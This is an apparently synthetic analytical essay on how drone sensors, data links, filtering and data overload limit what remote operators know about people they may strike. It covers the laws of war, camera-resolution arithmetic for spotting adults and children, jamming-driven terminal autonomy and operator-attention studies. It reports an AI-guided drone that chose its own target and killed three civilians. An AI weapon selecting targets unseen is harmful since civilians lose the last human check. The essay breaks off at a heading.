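# How the Amount and Filtering of Information in Drone Interfaces Affects What Operators Know About the People They May Strike

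## Remote operators and the facts on which a justified strike depends

The operators of an armed drone fly it, supervise it or approve what it does from elsewhere, sometimes from thousands of miles away. Everything they know about the people on the ground reaches them through an interface, which includes video, maps, alerts, chat, voice and the controls themselves. *Design for responsibility* (de Greef and Leveringhaus, 2015) argues that such an interface can give operators too little information or too much. They can get too little when, for instance, software filters the sensor data and passes on only a selection. They can get too much because a drone with many sensors stays in the air for hours and produces more data than one person can process. In both cases, operators struggle to pick out the morally relevant facts, meaning those that bear on whether a strike is permissible.

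Undersupply and oversupply of information are hard to fix together. Adding a video feed helps with undersupply but makes oversupply worse, and adding a filter does the reverse. Whoever builds the filter also decides in advance which facts the operator has a chance of noticing, so the choice of facts matters as well as the amount of information.

De Greef and Leveringhaus use the term "moral perception" for knowledge of the morally relevant facts in a particular situation. An operator with excellent principles lacks moral perception if nobody has told her that a family sleeps in the house on her screen. They trace the idea to the Nuremberg trials, after which a soldier could no longer escape blame just by proving that he had followed orders. He also had to show that the order looked legitimate on the information he had, and that he could not have learned otherwise. An interface that hides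 facts therefore affects both what operators do and what others can fairly blame them for (philosophers call the latter the epistemic condition of responsibility).

Human-factors researchers use a related concept, situation awareness. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the standard account, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands what they mean, and projects what will happen next. The two concepts overlap but differ, because situation awareness is usually relative to the operator's task. An operator whose task is to hit a truck can be fully aware of its speed, heading and distance from the next bend while knowing nothing about the passengers.

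De Greef and Leveringhaus inferred the claim about undersupply and oversupply from general research on automation and did not measure how often operators miss such facts. They used the claim mainly to motivate a "partnership architecture", a design in which human and machine each form their own view of the scene. They also saw benefits in distance. An operator in no danger feels less stress than a soldier under fire, and they cite the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, where frightened American troops read everything they saw as confirmation that the villagers were guerrillas. Too little stress is also harmful, however, because bored people make worse decisions. Drones also carry more and better sensors than a fighter jet and can wait longer for a street to empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) makes a similar point about remote-controlled robots,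 which let their users look around the next corner before they act. A fair assessment compares a drone operator's view with what a pilot or an infantryman would have known, which was often very little.

### Who the operators are

The word "operator" covers several jobs, and they differ in how much of the scene a person gets to see.

The most familiar remote operators are the crews of remotely piloted drones such as the American Predator and Reaper. One person flies the aircraft over a satellite link, another works the camera, and others help them interpret what it shows. These crews see a great deal of video and choose, within their orders, where to look. Puscas reports that operators in studies of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera", meaning that they cared about getting the camera where the mission needed it and would gladly leave roll, pitch and yaw to the machine. Aviation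 Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* notes that drones were supposed to need smaller crews but turned out to be labour-intensive.

That is one reason armed forces want a single person to supervise several partly autonomous drones. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a system already used at the front, so far for carrying cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes for the whole group, and the drones fly them without GPS. The operator switches between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. Strike units work in much the same way. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group assigns up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot, who connects for a few minutes to line up each strike. Targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres from the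 launch point, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. A pilot who joins at the end has not watched the approach and so must rely on others to know who lives or moves near the target.

The number of drones per operator is rising quickly. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cites a 2007 prediction that one controller could never reliably handle more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy, and treats that limit as surpassed. In the United States, TWZ (2026) reported plans for an autumn demonstration in which one operator would direct a swarm of LUCAS strike drones. But controlling a drone is much easier than knowing who is beneath it, and the number of drones per operator doesn't measure that knowledge.

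A third kind of operator approves or rejects a target that software proposes. De Greef and Leveringhaus give the example of Taranis, a British experimental drone. Its makers described a future test in which the aircraft would search an area along a programmed path, identify a target and request permission from mission control to attack. Puscas points out that such a weapon is not autonomous as such, because a human still decides whether to engage. But the approver may not have flown the aircraft or chosen where the camera pointed.

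The most extreme case is a drone that finds and attacks people with no human decision about the particular target. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that a manufacturer confirmed that ten fully autonomous quadcopters, sent towards the front near Bakhmut in a one-off test, killed two Russian soldiers. Ukraine's rules bar fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. When drones attack this way, no operator perceives the target, and the relevant human knowledge is what the person who launched them already knew about the area.

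### What changes as machines take over more steps

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank distinguished ten levels of automation between manual control and full autonomy, based on what the machine does and what information it gives the human. A later model by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, which de Greef and Leveringhaus also discuss, is more useful for tracing where facts are lost. It splits a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

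Which stage is automated matters more than the overall level of automation. Automating the flying probably reduces the operator's moral perception only slightly and may free some attention, although the Lasar's Group pilot shows that it can also remove the long minutes of watching that used to come with flying. If software gathers the information, it controls where the camera points. If it also does the analysis, it determines what is classified as a person, a vehicle or a weapon. If it chooses the action, the operator starts from a proposal and has to look for reasons to refuse it.

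Puscas describes a further problem, the "automation conundrum". The more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its human supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. Reliability has this effect because people reasonably stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

### What the law of armed conflict requires an operator to know

Three rules determine most of what counts as a relevant fact in war.

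Under the principle of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and other military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In conflicts with armed groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains, the distinction is between fighters and people who take no direct part in hostilities or have stopped doing so. An attacker also may not target anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The ICRC includes in this group combatants who are in enemy hands, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A person's status can therefore change during a single flight. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codified much of this law, protects both people whom the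 attacker recognises as out of the fight and those whom the attacker *should* recognise as such in the circumstances, so failing to notice a surrender is not automatically a defence.

Even when the target is lawful, the treaty rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. De Greef and Leveringhaus instead describe proportionality as a ban on using more force than the objective needs, which is closer to what lawyers discuss under military necessity. An operator applying their version needs facts about the target and the weapon, but under the treaty rule the operator must also estimate who else is there and what the strike would achieve.

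Precautions in attack are the duties to establish the facts on which a justified strike depends and to act on them. Article 57 of the Protocol lists these duties, and Quéguiner (2006) goes through them in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57 does not restrict this last duty to planners, so on a natural reading it also applies to the person watching the screen in the final seconds.

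According to Quéguiner, the law does not require attackers to be certain or to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment, but they must systematically use the best means reasonably available and seek more information when in doubt. Mere suspicion is not enough to justify a strike. By that reasoning, a force with a drone overhead is less able than an artillery battery to claim that it could not observe its target. Lack of time is the usual obstacle to gathering information. Quéguiner cites Human Rights Watch's finding that in Iraq in 2003, the assessment of civilian harm worked fairly well for targets that American planners had studied in advance, but badly for targets that appeared suddenly.

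Governments are now discussing how these rules should bind autonomous weapons. The draft text of CCW GGE LAWS (2025), a group of government experts that meets in Geneva, would permit such weapons only in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In comments on the draft, ICRC (2026) pointed to the practical measures attached to that requirement and to a separate requirement that the weapon's operation be predictable and explainable. The talks have not yet produced a treaty. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November conference left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia. Whatever the rules, human judgement and control will do little good if the person exercising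 them lacks the relevant facts.

### Which of these facts a camera can show

The three rules give a checklist of six kinds of fact. The last is authority, which comes more from the chain of command and the rules of engagement (a force's own instructions on when its members may use weapons) than from the three rules. A strike without authority is wrong even if the target is legitimate.

| Fact | Why it matters | What a camera can show | What a camera cannot show |
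|---|---|---|---|
| The target's status and conduct | Distinction | A uniform, a weapon, someone firing or digging | Name, membership of an armed group, the reason for carrying a rifle |
| Signs of surrender or injury | Protection of people out of the fight | Raised hands, a dropped weapon, a body lying still | Spoken words, intention, whether a motionless person is unconscious or hiding |
| Civilians nearby | Proportionality, precautions | People in the open and within the frame | People indoors, under cover or just outside the frame |
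| Expected military gain | Proportionality | Equipment, and sometimes its movement | The target's role in the enemy's plans |
| Alternatives | Precautions | An emptier stretch of road ahead | Other weapons, other targets, a chance of capture |
| Authority for the strike | Lawful command, rules of engagement | Nothing | Who approved the strike, on what conditions, and whether the approval still holds |

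A camera helps most with detecting civilians in the open and observing conduct. It shows little about military gain and nothing about authority. Even the first row depends largely on background knowledge, because the same image of a man with a rifle could show a fighter, a guard or a farmer. Quéguiner gives the example of the 2003 American campaign against Iraqi leaders, in which the attackers located targets partly by intercepting satellite telephones and struck buildings on evidence that some high-ranking figure was inside. A telephone's position does not establish who is holding it. Quéguiner doubts that such strikes met the standard of distinction, and a sharper image of the roof would not have resolved that doubt.

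He adds that in the great majority of attacks, the people who decide rely on indirect information from intelligence or reconnaissance services. That information passes through several stages before it reaches a drone operator. A sensor records the part of the scene at which a person or a program has pointed it, and a data link carries the recording to a ground station. Analysts, commanders and troops near the target watch the same feed or draw on other sources, and relay what they believe by voice and chat. Software selects, ranks or summarises some of the material before the operator sees it, a step known as pre-filtering. The screen then presents the remainder as video, symbols and text, which the operator uses to make a judgement. The order can vary. For example, software may filter the video before any analyst watches it. A fact lost at an early stage can reach the operator only if another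 channel happens to carry it. Errors can also spread, because once somebody has typed "fighter" into the chat, the next reader sees the word without the doubtful image it was based on.

Most of the evidence about how this path loses facts comes from remotely piloted drones and simulations. Much less exists for people who supervise a swarm or approve a software proposal. Similarly, Puscas observes that the vast majority of research on weapon interfaces concerns automation, meaning predictable systems that follow fixed rules, rather than autonomy. She thinks the lessons largely carry over, because the person at the controls often cannot tell the difference and faces similar problems. That seems right for human limits such as attention, which do not depend on how the machine works. It is less safe to assume for the machine's own errors, which are harder to anticipate in a system that learns.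 The Ukrainian accounts describe pilots saved and, in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's case, cargo deliveries that doubled within a month, but they do not measure what an operator with five drones knows about the people beneath them.

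## What sensors, data links and briefings leave out

The losses start in the camera. Each pixel covers a small angle of the camera's view, and the width of ground in it is roughly the distance to the scene multiplied by that angle in radians. If a pixel covers 20 microradians (millionths of a radian) and the camera is 5 kilometres away, the width is 5,000 m × 0.00002 = 0.10 m, or 10 centimetres. A phone in someone's hand then takes up a pixel or two and blends into its surroundings.

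The number of pixels a person fills depends on how the person's size is measured. Imaging engineers often use the square root of the visible area. In *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues used 0.75 metres for the actors in a US Army experiment published in 2010. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a person of that size spans 7.5 pixels, or 3.75 line pairs. A line pair is one dark and one light stripe, which take at least two pixels to show.

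In 1958 John Johnson, a night-vision researcher, worked out that a target must span 1.0 line pairs for detection (noticing something of military interest), 4.0 for recognition (telling a tank from a jeep) and 6.4 for identification (telling which tank it is). *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) explains that each value marks the point at which a group of observers succeeds half the time. Designers tend to forget these conditions when they use the numbers. A later model, ACQUIRE, lowered the values to 0.75, 3.0 and 6.0 and took both dimensions of the target into account, so its values suit the 0.75-metre figure better.

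For chances of success other than 50%, these models use the formula r^E / (1 + r^E), where r is the number of line pairs on the target divided by the number needed for 50% success, and E = 2.7 + 0.7r. The table applies this formula to the adult and to a five-year-old. A child 1.1 metres tall with an adult's proportions measures about 0.47 metres on the same scale, or 4.7 pixels (2.35 line pairs).

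| Task | Line pairs for 50% success (ACQUIRE) | Adult at 5 km | Child at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.75 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Recognition | 3.0 | 69% | 31% |
| Identification | 6.0 | 19% | 6% |

With Johnson's original criterion of 4.0 line pairs for recognition, the chance of recognising the adult drops from 69% to about 45%. In either case the crew would almost certainly notice that something is there but would often be unable to tell what it is. For the crew to identify the adult half the time, the camera would have to be within about 3.1 kilometres, and for the child within about 2 kilometres. A 50% chance of identification is a low standard for a decision to kill. According to Leachtenauer, an imaging researcher, 90% success requires 1.75 times as many line pairs, so the camera would have to be within 1.8 kilometres of the adult.

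These percentages are illustrations, not predictions for any real drone. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) showed that the Johnson criteria are inaccurate for many modern cameras. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which detection required 0.5 line pairs in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. If detection requires 2.5 line pairs, the formula gives an 82% chance of detecting the adult and only 45% for the child, so a child could easily go unnoticed in a busy market. By a traditional rule of thumb, a moving target needs only two-thirds as many line pairs. Observers also differ a good deal. In a 1995 experiment, military observers were more likely to react to a stimulus, while civilians tended to wait until they were certain.

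Johnson's categories suit vehicles better than people, because they include identifying the model, which doesn't apply to a person. Boettcher and colleagues came closer to what distinction requires. They filmed actors dressed as nine kinds of person, including American soldiers, local inhabitants, rural insurgents with a rifle or a rocket launcher, labourers with a shovel or a stack of pipes, and reporters with a microphone boom or a camera. They then blurred the footage by varying amounts and measured how much detail trained observers, most of them active-duty military, needed to tell the nine apart.

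On the Army's newer scale of difficulty, where a higher number means that observers need more detail, daytime video from an ordinary camera scored 12 and video from the two thermal cameras scored 16 and 17. The gap between video and still images was much larger. Daytime video from a short-wave infrared camera scored 11, and stills from the same camera scored 52. In each video, which lasted ten seconds or less, the actor walked in a square and showed every side, whereas a still showed only the front or the left. A crew that gets only a glimpse is therefore much worse off than one would expect from the pixel count.

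Even a perfect score in this experiment would mean only that observers had matched the costumes. The local inhabitant and the rural insurgent both wore local dress, and one of the main differences was whether the actor held a broom or a rifle, which would not help an observer tell an armed farmer from an insurgent.

### Zooming in, and other reasons for a poor picture

Zooming in makes a blurry figure clearer but reduces the area in view, because a camera has a fixed number of pixels. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels covers 192 by 108 metres if the camera looks straight down. At 5 centimetres per pixel, the adult spans 7.5 line pairs and the chance of identification rises from 19% to 69%, but the frame covers only 96 by 54 metres, a quarter of the area. An operator needs detail about one person to judge distinction and a count of everyone nearby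 to judge proportionality, so using a single camera means trading one against the other. A second camera would help, but someone would have to monitor it.

Infrared cameras work at night, and those that detect heat also work better in fog, but they remove colour and with it many markings. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 2003 test with tanks in which observers needed 7.5 line pairs of resolution in visible light and 11.5 in infrared. With small boats, observers needed fewer line pairs in infrared than in visible light. Targets are hardest to make out in infrared when they are nearly the same temperature as their background and their outlines disappear.

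Viewing angle may matter more for judgements about people. From directly overhead, an adult appears as a head and shoulders, perhaps 0.5 by 0.3 metres. On the square-root measure that is 0.39 metres, less than the five-year-old seen from the side. Height, probably the best single clue to age, can't be seen unless the person casts a shadow. Most drone cameras point down at a slant, which shows some of a person's height, but less of it is visible as the angle steepens. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a study in which the share of correct identifications varied by as much as 60% with the angle, even though the targets were aircraft, which have distinctive shapes.

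Software then compresses the video to fit through a data link, discarding fine detail. Researchers model compression partly as extra blur. If compression halved the number of usable line pairs, the chance of recognising the adult at 5 kilometres would fall from 69% to 19%. Enhancing the picture afterwards may not help much. In a 2008 study, higher contrast did not significantly improve recognition, perhaps because the features that mattered had never shown up in the image.

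The link also adds delay. If the picture is two seconds old, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 28 metres further along than it appears. The weapon's flight time usually matters more. If a missile takes 25 seconds to arrive, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 35 metres before it lands. The nearest edge of the zoomed-in frame is 27 metres from a target at the centre, so a passer-by who was outside the picture when the operator fired can be next to the target when the missile lands.

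### When nobody is watching

All of this depends on a camera pointing at the right place. *Firing Blind* (Maass and Currier, 2015), published in The Intercept, describes a leaked Pentagon study of how Joint Special Operations Command, the American headquarters for elite military units, hunted suspected terrorists in Yemen and Somalia between January 2011 and the summer of 2012. According to the article, the command was short of aircraft, and distance made the shortage much worse. In Iraq, more than 80% of such operations had taken place within 150 kilometres of an air base. From the main American base in Djibouti, most objectives in Yemen were about 500 kilometres away, and those in Somalia could be more than 1,000. Aircraft could spend half their flying time in transit, and maintaining three continuous patrols over Yemen took an average of 15 flights a day.

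Before a strike, commanders massed several aircraft over one target and stopped watching the others. The study called these interruptions "blinks". They matter because crews identify people on video largely by watching them without a break. A crew knows that the man by the wall is the man who left the house because it watched him walk there. After a ten-minute blink, he could have walked up to 840 metres in any direction, so the crew has to search more than two square kilometres and recognise him by his clothes, his walk or his phone. The unwatched man may also become a target later, and the crew that strikes him will then know less about who lives with him.

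The study's figures are old, and the military had a reason to stress the shortage because it wanted more drones and bases when the study circulated. Still, the admission that coverage had gaps is probably reliable, since the Obama administration was describing the campaign as precise at the time. According to Maass and Currier, the study treated the gaps mainly as an efficiency problem and barely mentioned that they could lead to killing the wrong people.

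### When the drone finishes the approach alone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the operator's view just before the strike. Both armies jam radio links so heavily that many drones have crashed before reaching their targets, and developers have responded by putting guidance software on the drones. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) describes software that locks onto the image of a target in the drone's camera, so that the drone can keep flying towards it after the pilot has lost contact. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex credited such a system with a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank.

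The earlier the pilot loses the view, the more the pilot misses. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes drones that fly the last few hundred metres on their own. At 100 km/h, 300 metres takes 11 seconds, in which a person can walk about 15 metres. If the link fails 2 kilometres out, the drone flies alone for 72 seconds and a person can walk about 100 metres. In that time, a family could come out of a house and get into a car, or a soldier could put down his rifle and raise his hands. The longer case is realistic, because Mex described setting the aim point two or three kilometres from a car and letting the software adjust.

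The software follows types of objects, and Mex's system was trained to recognize motorcycles, cars and similar things. Unless someone has also trained the software to detect bystanders and break off, it will keep following a car after a child climbs in.

Ukraine reserves the decision to strike for humans, and the pilot makes it by locking the software onto a target. By the time the drone hits, the pilot's last view of the street may be up to a minute old. Calling off an attack, as the law requires in some cases, takes someone who can still see the target and stop the weapon, and nobody can do either once the link is lost. Pilots therefore have to take precautions before locking on, by choosing places where little is likely to change in the next minute. Artillery crews have the same problem for the whole flight of a shell, so a drone that flies 2 kilometres without a link is no worse in this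 respect than some older weapons, but it loses much of the advantage that made drones look more discriminating.

This kind of guidance is now common. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) counts 130 Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The drones had a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and homed in on their targets semi-autonomously. The number of civilians who use the same roads matters a great deal in such strikes, and the pilot has to know it in advance.

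Most of these systems do not find, select and attack a target entirely by themselves (CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*). A Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently had more autonomy. Kramer (2026) reported the case for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to a summary by The Insider, Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators sent the drone to a petrol station and that its software chose the target on the final stretch. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians, including a 19-year-old student.

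A working video link might not have saved them, because the operators had already picked a petrol station in a city as the target. But the autonomous approach removed the last chance for a person to see who was standing there.

### Facts that no camera shows

Even a perfect picture would leave out much of what makes a strike legitimate. Picek (2014), in *Technology, Ethical Responsibility, and Blameworthiness in Just War Theory*, argues that commanders know far more than individual soldiers about why a target matters, and therefore about whether attacking it is necessary and proportionate. A drone pilot learns some of this in a pre-mission briefing, which covers the area, possible enemy activity, known civilian locations and the friendly operation she is supporting. After that she depends on her sensors and on what others tell her by radio or text. She can't walk round to the back of a house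 or take a risk herself to find out more.

Suppose a commander approves a strike on a house, believing that only the target is inside, and the pilot then sees two more people go in. If the briefing gave her only a code name and a location, she can report the two people but can't weigh the risk to them against the military gain. The approval may also depend on a condition, such as no children being present. If the pilot was told only that she is cleared to fire, she won't know when that condition is no longer met.

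The operator also cannot see the grounds for treating somebody as a target. Maass and Currier report that in Yemen and Somalia, intercepted communications made up more than half of the intelligence on targets, and much of it came from foreign partners. Analysts had only 160 reports of mobile-phone data a month for Somalia and 50 for Yemen, compared with 8,900 for Afghanistan. When a camera finds a man with a phone in the expected place, the video supports only the intelligence about his location, though the crew may feel that it confirms the rest. It does not show whether the phone's owner is who the analysts think he is or has done what they think he did, and a database entry about him may be out of date.

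Partners can also leave things out on purpose. In 2011, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had killed a local governor in Yemen because Yemeni officials had not told them he was at a gathering of al-Qaeda figures. "We think we got played," one of them said. The Yemeni government disputed the report.

Dividing knowledge in this way isn't wrong in itself. A pilot doesn't need an informant's name, and withholding it may keep the informant alive. A strike can be well founded even if nobody in the crew knows all the reasons for it, as long as someone who does also learns what the crew is seeing. The danger is that the commander relies on the crew to spot problems while the crew assumes the commander has already ruled them out.

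### Filling the gaps with proxies

Crews and analysts fill these gaps by inferring from what they can see. According to a leaked British document on targeted killing in Afghanistan, quoted by Maass and Currier, analysts watched a fixed location, followed anyone who left it and checked whether a phone signal moved the same way. Clothing and gait could then help establish positive identification, the military standard of reasonable certainty that a proposed target is legitimate.

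Such clues can help a crew find a man again after losing sight of him for a few minutes. If three people are now in the street, the colour of his coat may be enough to pick him out. The clues are much weaker evidence of whether a stranger is a fighter. The American label "military-age male", which figured in the 2010 strike in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, combines apparent age with apparent sex. Suppose that 200 such men live in a district and ten of them are fighters. A man who matches the label then has a 5% chance of being a fighter. If all ten fighters and 40 of the other men carry rifles, seeing a rifle as well raises the chance to 10 in 50, or 20%, but four out of five men who match both clues are still not fighters.

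Using age and sex to identify fighters also leads to predictable errors. It makes civilian men look like fighters and can hide a woman who is taking part in the fighting. These proxies are least reliable when the image is poorest, because an adolescent seen from above and only a few pixels across can easily pass for a man. Soldiers on the ground rely on similar clues, but they can sometimes shout a question and wait for an answer.

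### How much long observation makes up for

Drones have a large advantage over most other means of observing a target because they can watch it for longer. A crew that has watched a house for two days may know how many children live there and when they leave for school, which the pilot of a fast jet would not know. The experiment by Boettcher and colleagues gives this some support, because people were far easier to classify from a few seconds of movement than from a still image. Picek adds that a drone crew is in live contact with soldiers in the field and with intelligence staff, whereas the pilot of a manned aircraft supporting ground troops works mostly from the briefing, with limited radio contact.

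Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, accepts that fighting through a screen hides the opponent's face and body, which normally make killing harder. But crews spend most of their time on surveillance, and he argues that people who watch a man for long enough start to imagine his life. He calls this "empathic bridging" and bases the idea on media interviews with drone pilots and their commanders. He doesn't think it generally stops crews from killing.

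Interviews are weak evidence of how often this happens. A crew may empathize with a man after watching him play with his children, and feel that it knows him, without knowing whether he plans attacks. Michael Flynn, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had wanted more surveillance but told The Intercept that the United States relied too much on technical sources, including "just looking at somebody with unmanned aerial vehicles". Picek also has reservations, because networks rank and conceal parts of the information before it reaches a drone pilot. Casualty figures don't settle the matter. Picek cites an estimate that civilians made up about 10% of those killed by drones in Pakistan between 2004 and 2012, but notes that others have challenged such figures.

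Long observation probably gives crews a better idea of who is near a targeted person, but it helps them much less in understanding why he is a target. It requires a drone that can stay over one place for days, a working link and a crew free to watch. The American force in Yemen often lacked the aircraft for this. A Ukrainian pilot who connects to each of five bombers for a few minutes has no time for it, and if the enemy jams the link, he may not see the last minute before the strike either.

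## What happens when there is more data than a crew can take in

American crews over Yemen kept losing sight of people because they had too few aircraft, while analysts watching Afghanistan had more video than they could follow. *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reported that the intelligence gathered by drones and other surveillance technology had risen by 1,600% since September 2001. Every day, Air Force staff reviewed 1,000 hours of video, 1,000 high-altitude photographs and hundreds of hours of intercepted signals, mostly phone calls. One of them, a 25-year-old lieutenant, watched ten screens for 12 hours a day while following as many as 30 chats, talking on the phone and listening to the pilot of a spy plane. Even if he had done nothing but watch the video, he could have given each screen an average of only 72 minutes per shift.

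Staffing had not kept up with the number of drones. *As Drone Use Surges, Pilots Report High Stress Levels* (Khan, 2011) reports that the Pentagon went from about 50 drones to about 7,000 in a decade, and quotes an Air Force psychologist as saying "There's just not enough people." Nearly half of the drone operators in an Air Force survey reported high stress, and long hours and staff shortages were a major source. Military officials cited information overload as an underlying cause of the Uruzgan strike.

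However, "overload" covers at least four ways of missing something, and only some of them have much to do with the amount of data.

### Too many screens, and too much on one screen

In *How Effective is Human Visual Surveillance Performance?*, Sulman, Sanocki and colleagues (2008) asked observers to look for target events on several surveillance displays at once. With four displays the observers missed 20% of the targets, and with nine they missed 60%. They also did worse when two events came close together.

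If events are equally common on every display, an observer with four displays catches 80% of their events, or 3.2 displays' worth, while an observer with nine catches 40%, or 3.6 displays' worth. The five extra displays add little to the total and halve the chance of noticing any particular event. That trade-off might be acceptable for getting a general idea of activity in a province. It is a poor one for a strike, because the relevant facts concern the people in one street, and events noticed on other screens don't make up for missing a child there.

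People also miss things on a single screen. For *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) staged a scene in an alley where four people push each other about, apparently deal in drugs and steal a bicycle. After half a minute, a woman walks into the background and looks straight into the camera. She is visible for nine seconds. In one version she leaves a suspicious parcel on the ground, and in the other she is dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder. The viewers were 84 infantry soldiers who regularly monitored security cameras and 87 civilians who had never done so. The researchers asked them to describe aloud anything threatening, as if to a colleague on the ground.

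Afterwards, 66% of the viewers could not correctly report the woman, 79% could not correctly report the pirate, and 55% could not correctly report the parcel, even though the parcel was the sort of thing they were supposed to be looking for. The soldiers did no better than the civilians. In a separate test, all 20 people saw the woman when the researchers asked them to look for her, so image quality was not the problem. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people who are concentrating on one thing fail to see another in plain view.

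The 66% includes viewers who noticed somebody but described her wrongly (one reported a man with a saxophone). If any mention of a figure in the background counts as noticing her, 39% missed her overall and 24% missed her when she had the parcel. This looser count is of some use for judging drone crews, because a vague impression of somebody by the wall is enough reason to look again, but 24% is still a high rate for missing a person entirely.

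The mechanism probably carries over to drone video, because following an armed man is at least as absorbing as watching a bicycle theft, though a village filmed from the air differs a good deal from an alley filmed from nearby. Speed also affects whether people notice an unexpected object. According to Neuroscience News, Pascal Wallisch and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,493 people in total and found that they readily noticed fast objects, whether or not they were attending to them, but not slow ones. Pedestrians usually move slowly across a drone video. At 10 centimetres per pixel, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second takes more than two minutes to cross a high-definition frame.

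People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Näsholm and colleagues cite a simulated baggage search in which people missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. If a crew rarely encounters surrenders, it is more likely to overlook one.

### Switching between tasks

Operators usually have to read chat, listen to the radio, check maps and answer their commanders while they watch video. Shanker and Richtel describe US Army tests in which soldiers who operated a tank while monitoring remote video often failed to see targets right around them.

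Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured some of these effects. Twelve people, nine of them reserve officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They had to reroute the drones when plans changed, make sure each drone attacked the right target on time, and answer questions from a superior in a chat window. Each person did an easier session with seven unexpected changes and a harder one with 13.

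The researchers recorded how long drones waited for help. Participants spent an average of 82 seconds solving a drone's problem, and drones spent an average of 35 seconds queueing behind another. Drones waited far longer, 264 seconds, when the participant was not busy with anything else but had not realised that the drone needed attention. This unnoticed time increased significantly in the harder session. Measuring how busy operators are therefore misses much of the problem, because people can lose track of a situation even when they are not busy.

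One version of the interface highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Participants who used it fixated on improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak evidence. The failure is still plausible, and it would be worrying if it led operators to miss information about who had just walked up to the target.

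### The long watch

The same job can involve both too much data and too little to do. According to MIT News, Predator operators work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time watching and waiting. Researchers have known since studies of radar operators after the Second World War that attention declines during such a watch, an effect they call the vigilance decrement. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that the decline was most pronounced after 30 minutes in the original two-hour task, but that it can begin within five minutes on some tasks.

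Wohleber and colleagues (2019) looked for the same decline among people supervising drones. For two hours, 131 students oversaw four simulated aircraft. In the hardest task, a still photograph showed between two and seven tanks, and software marked those it classified as hostile with red squares. Friendly and hostile tanks differed slightly in dimensions and gun length. The student had 20 seconds to decide whether to authorise the strike. The software's recommendations were right 87% of the time for one group and 60% for the other.

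In the group with the worse software, accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level, a very large drop. In the group with better software, accuracy fell less and for a shorter time. Performance on an easier task, counting green diamonds on a map, declined much less.

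The students were not overloaded. Tasks came up about twice a minute, and the students rated their workload at 36 out of 100 on average. The late recovery also suggests that motivation strongly affected their performance, since they could see on the map that the drones were nearly home. Because these were students judging tanks, the exact timing may not apply to trained crews judging people. But a shorter shift or a second person would probably help more with this kind of failure than reducing the amount of data would.

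An operator who responds quickly to alerts may still have stopped following the scene. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, people supervised simulated vehicles for four hours and had to do something only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Over the four hours, they generally reacted faster to events generated by the system but became less able to keep their attention on the task.

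### Giving decision-makers more information

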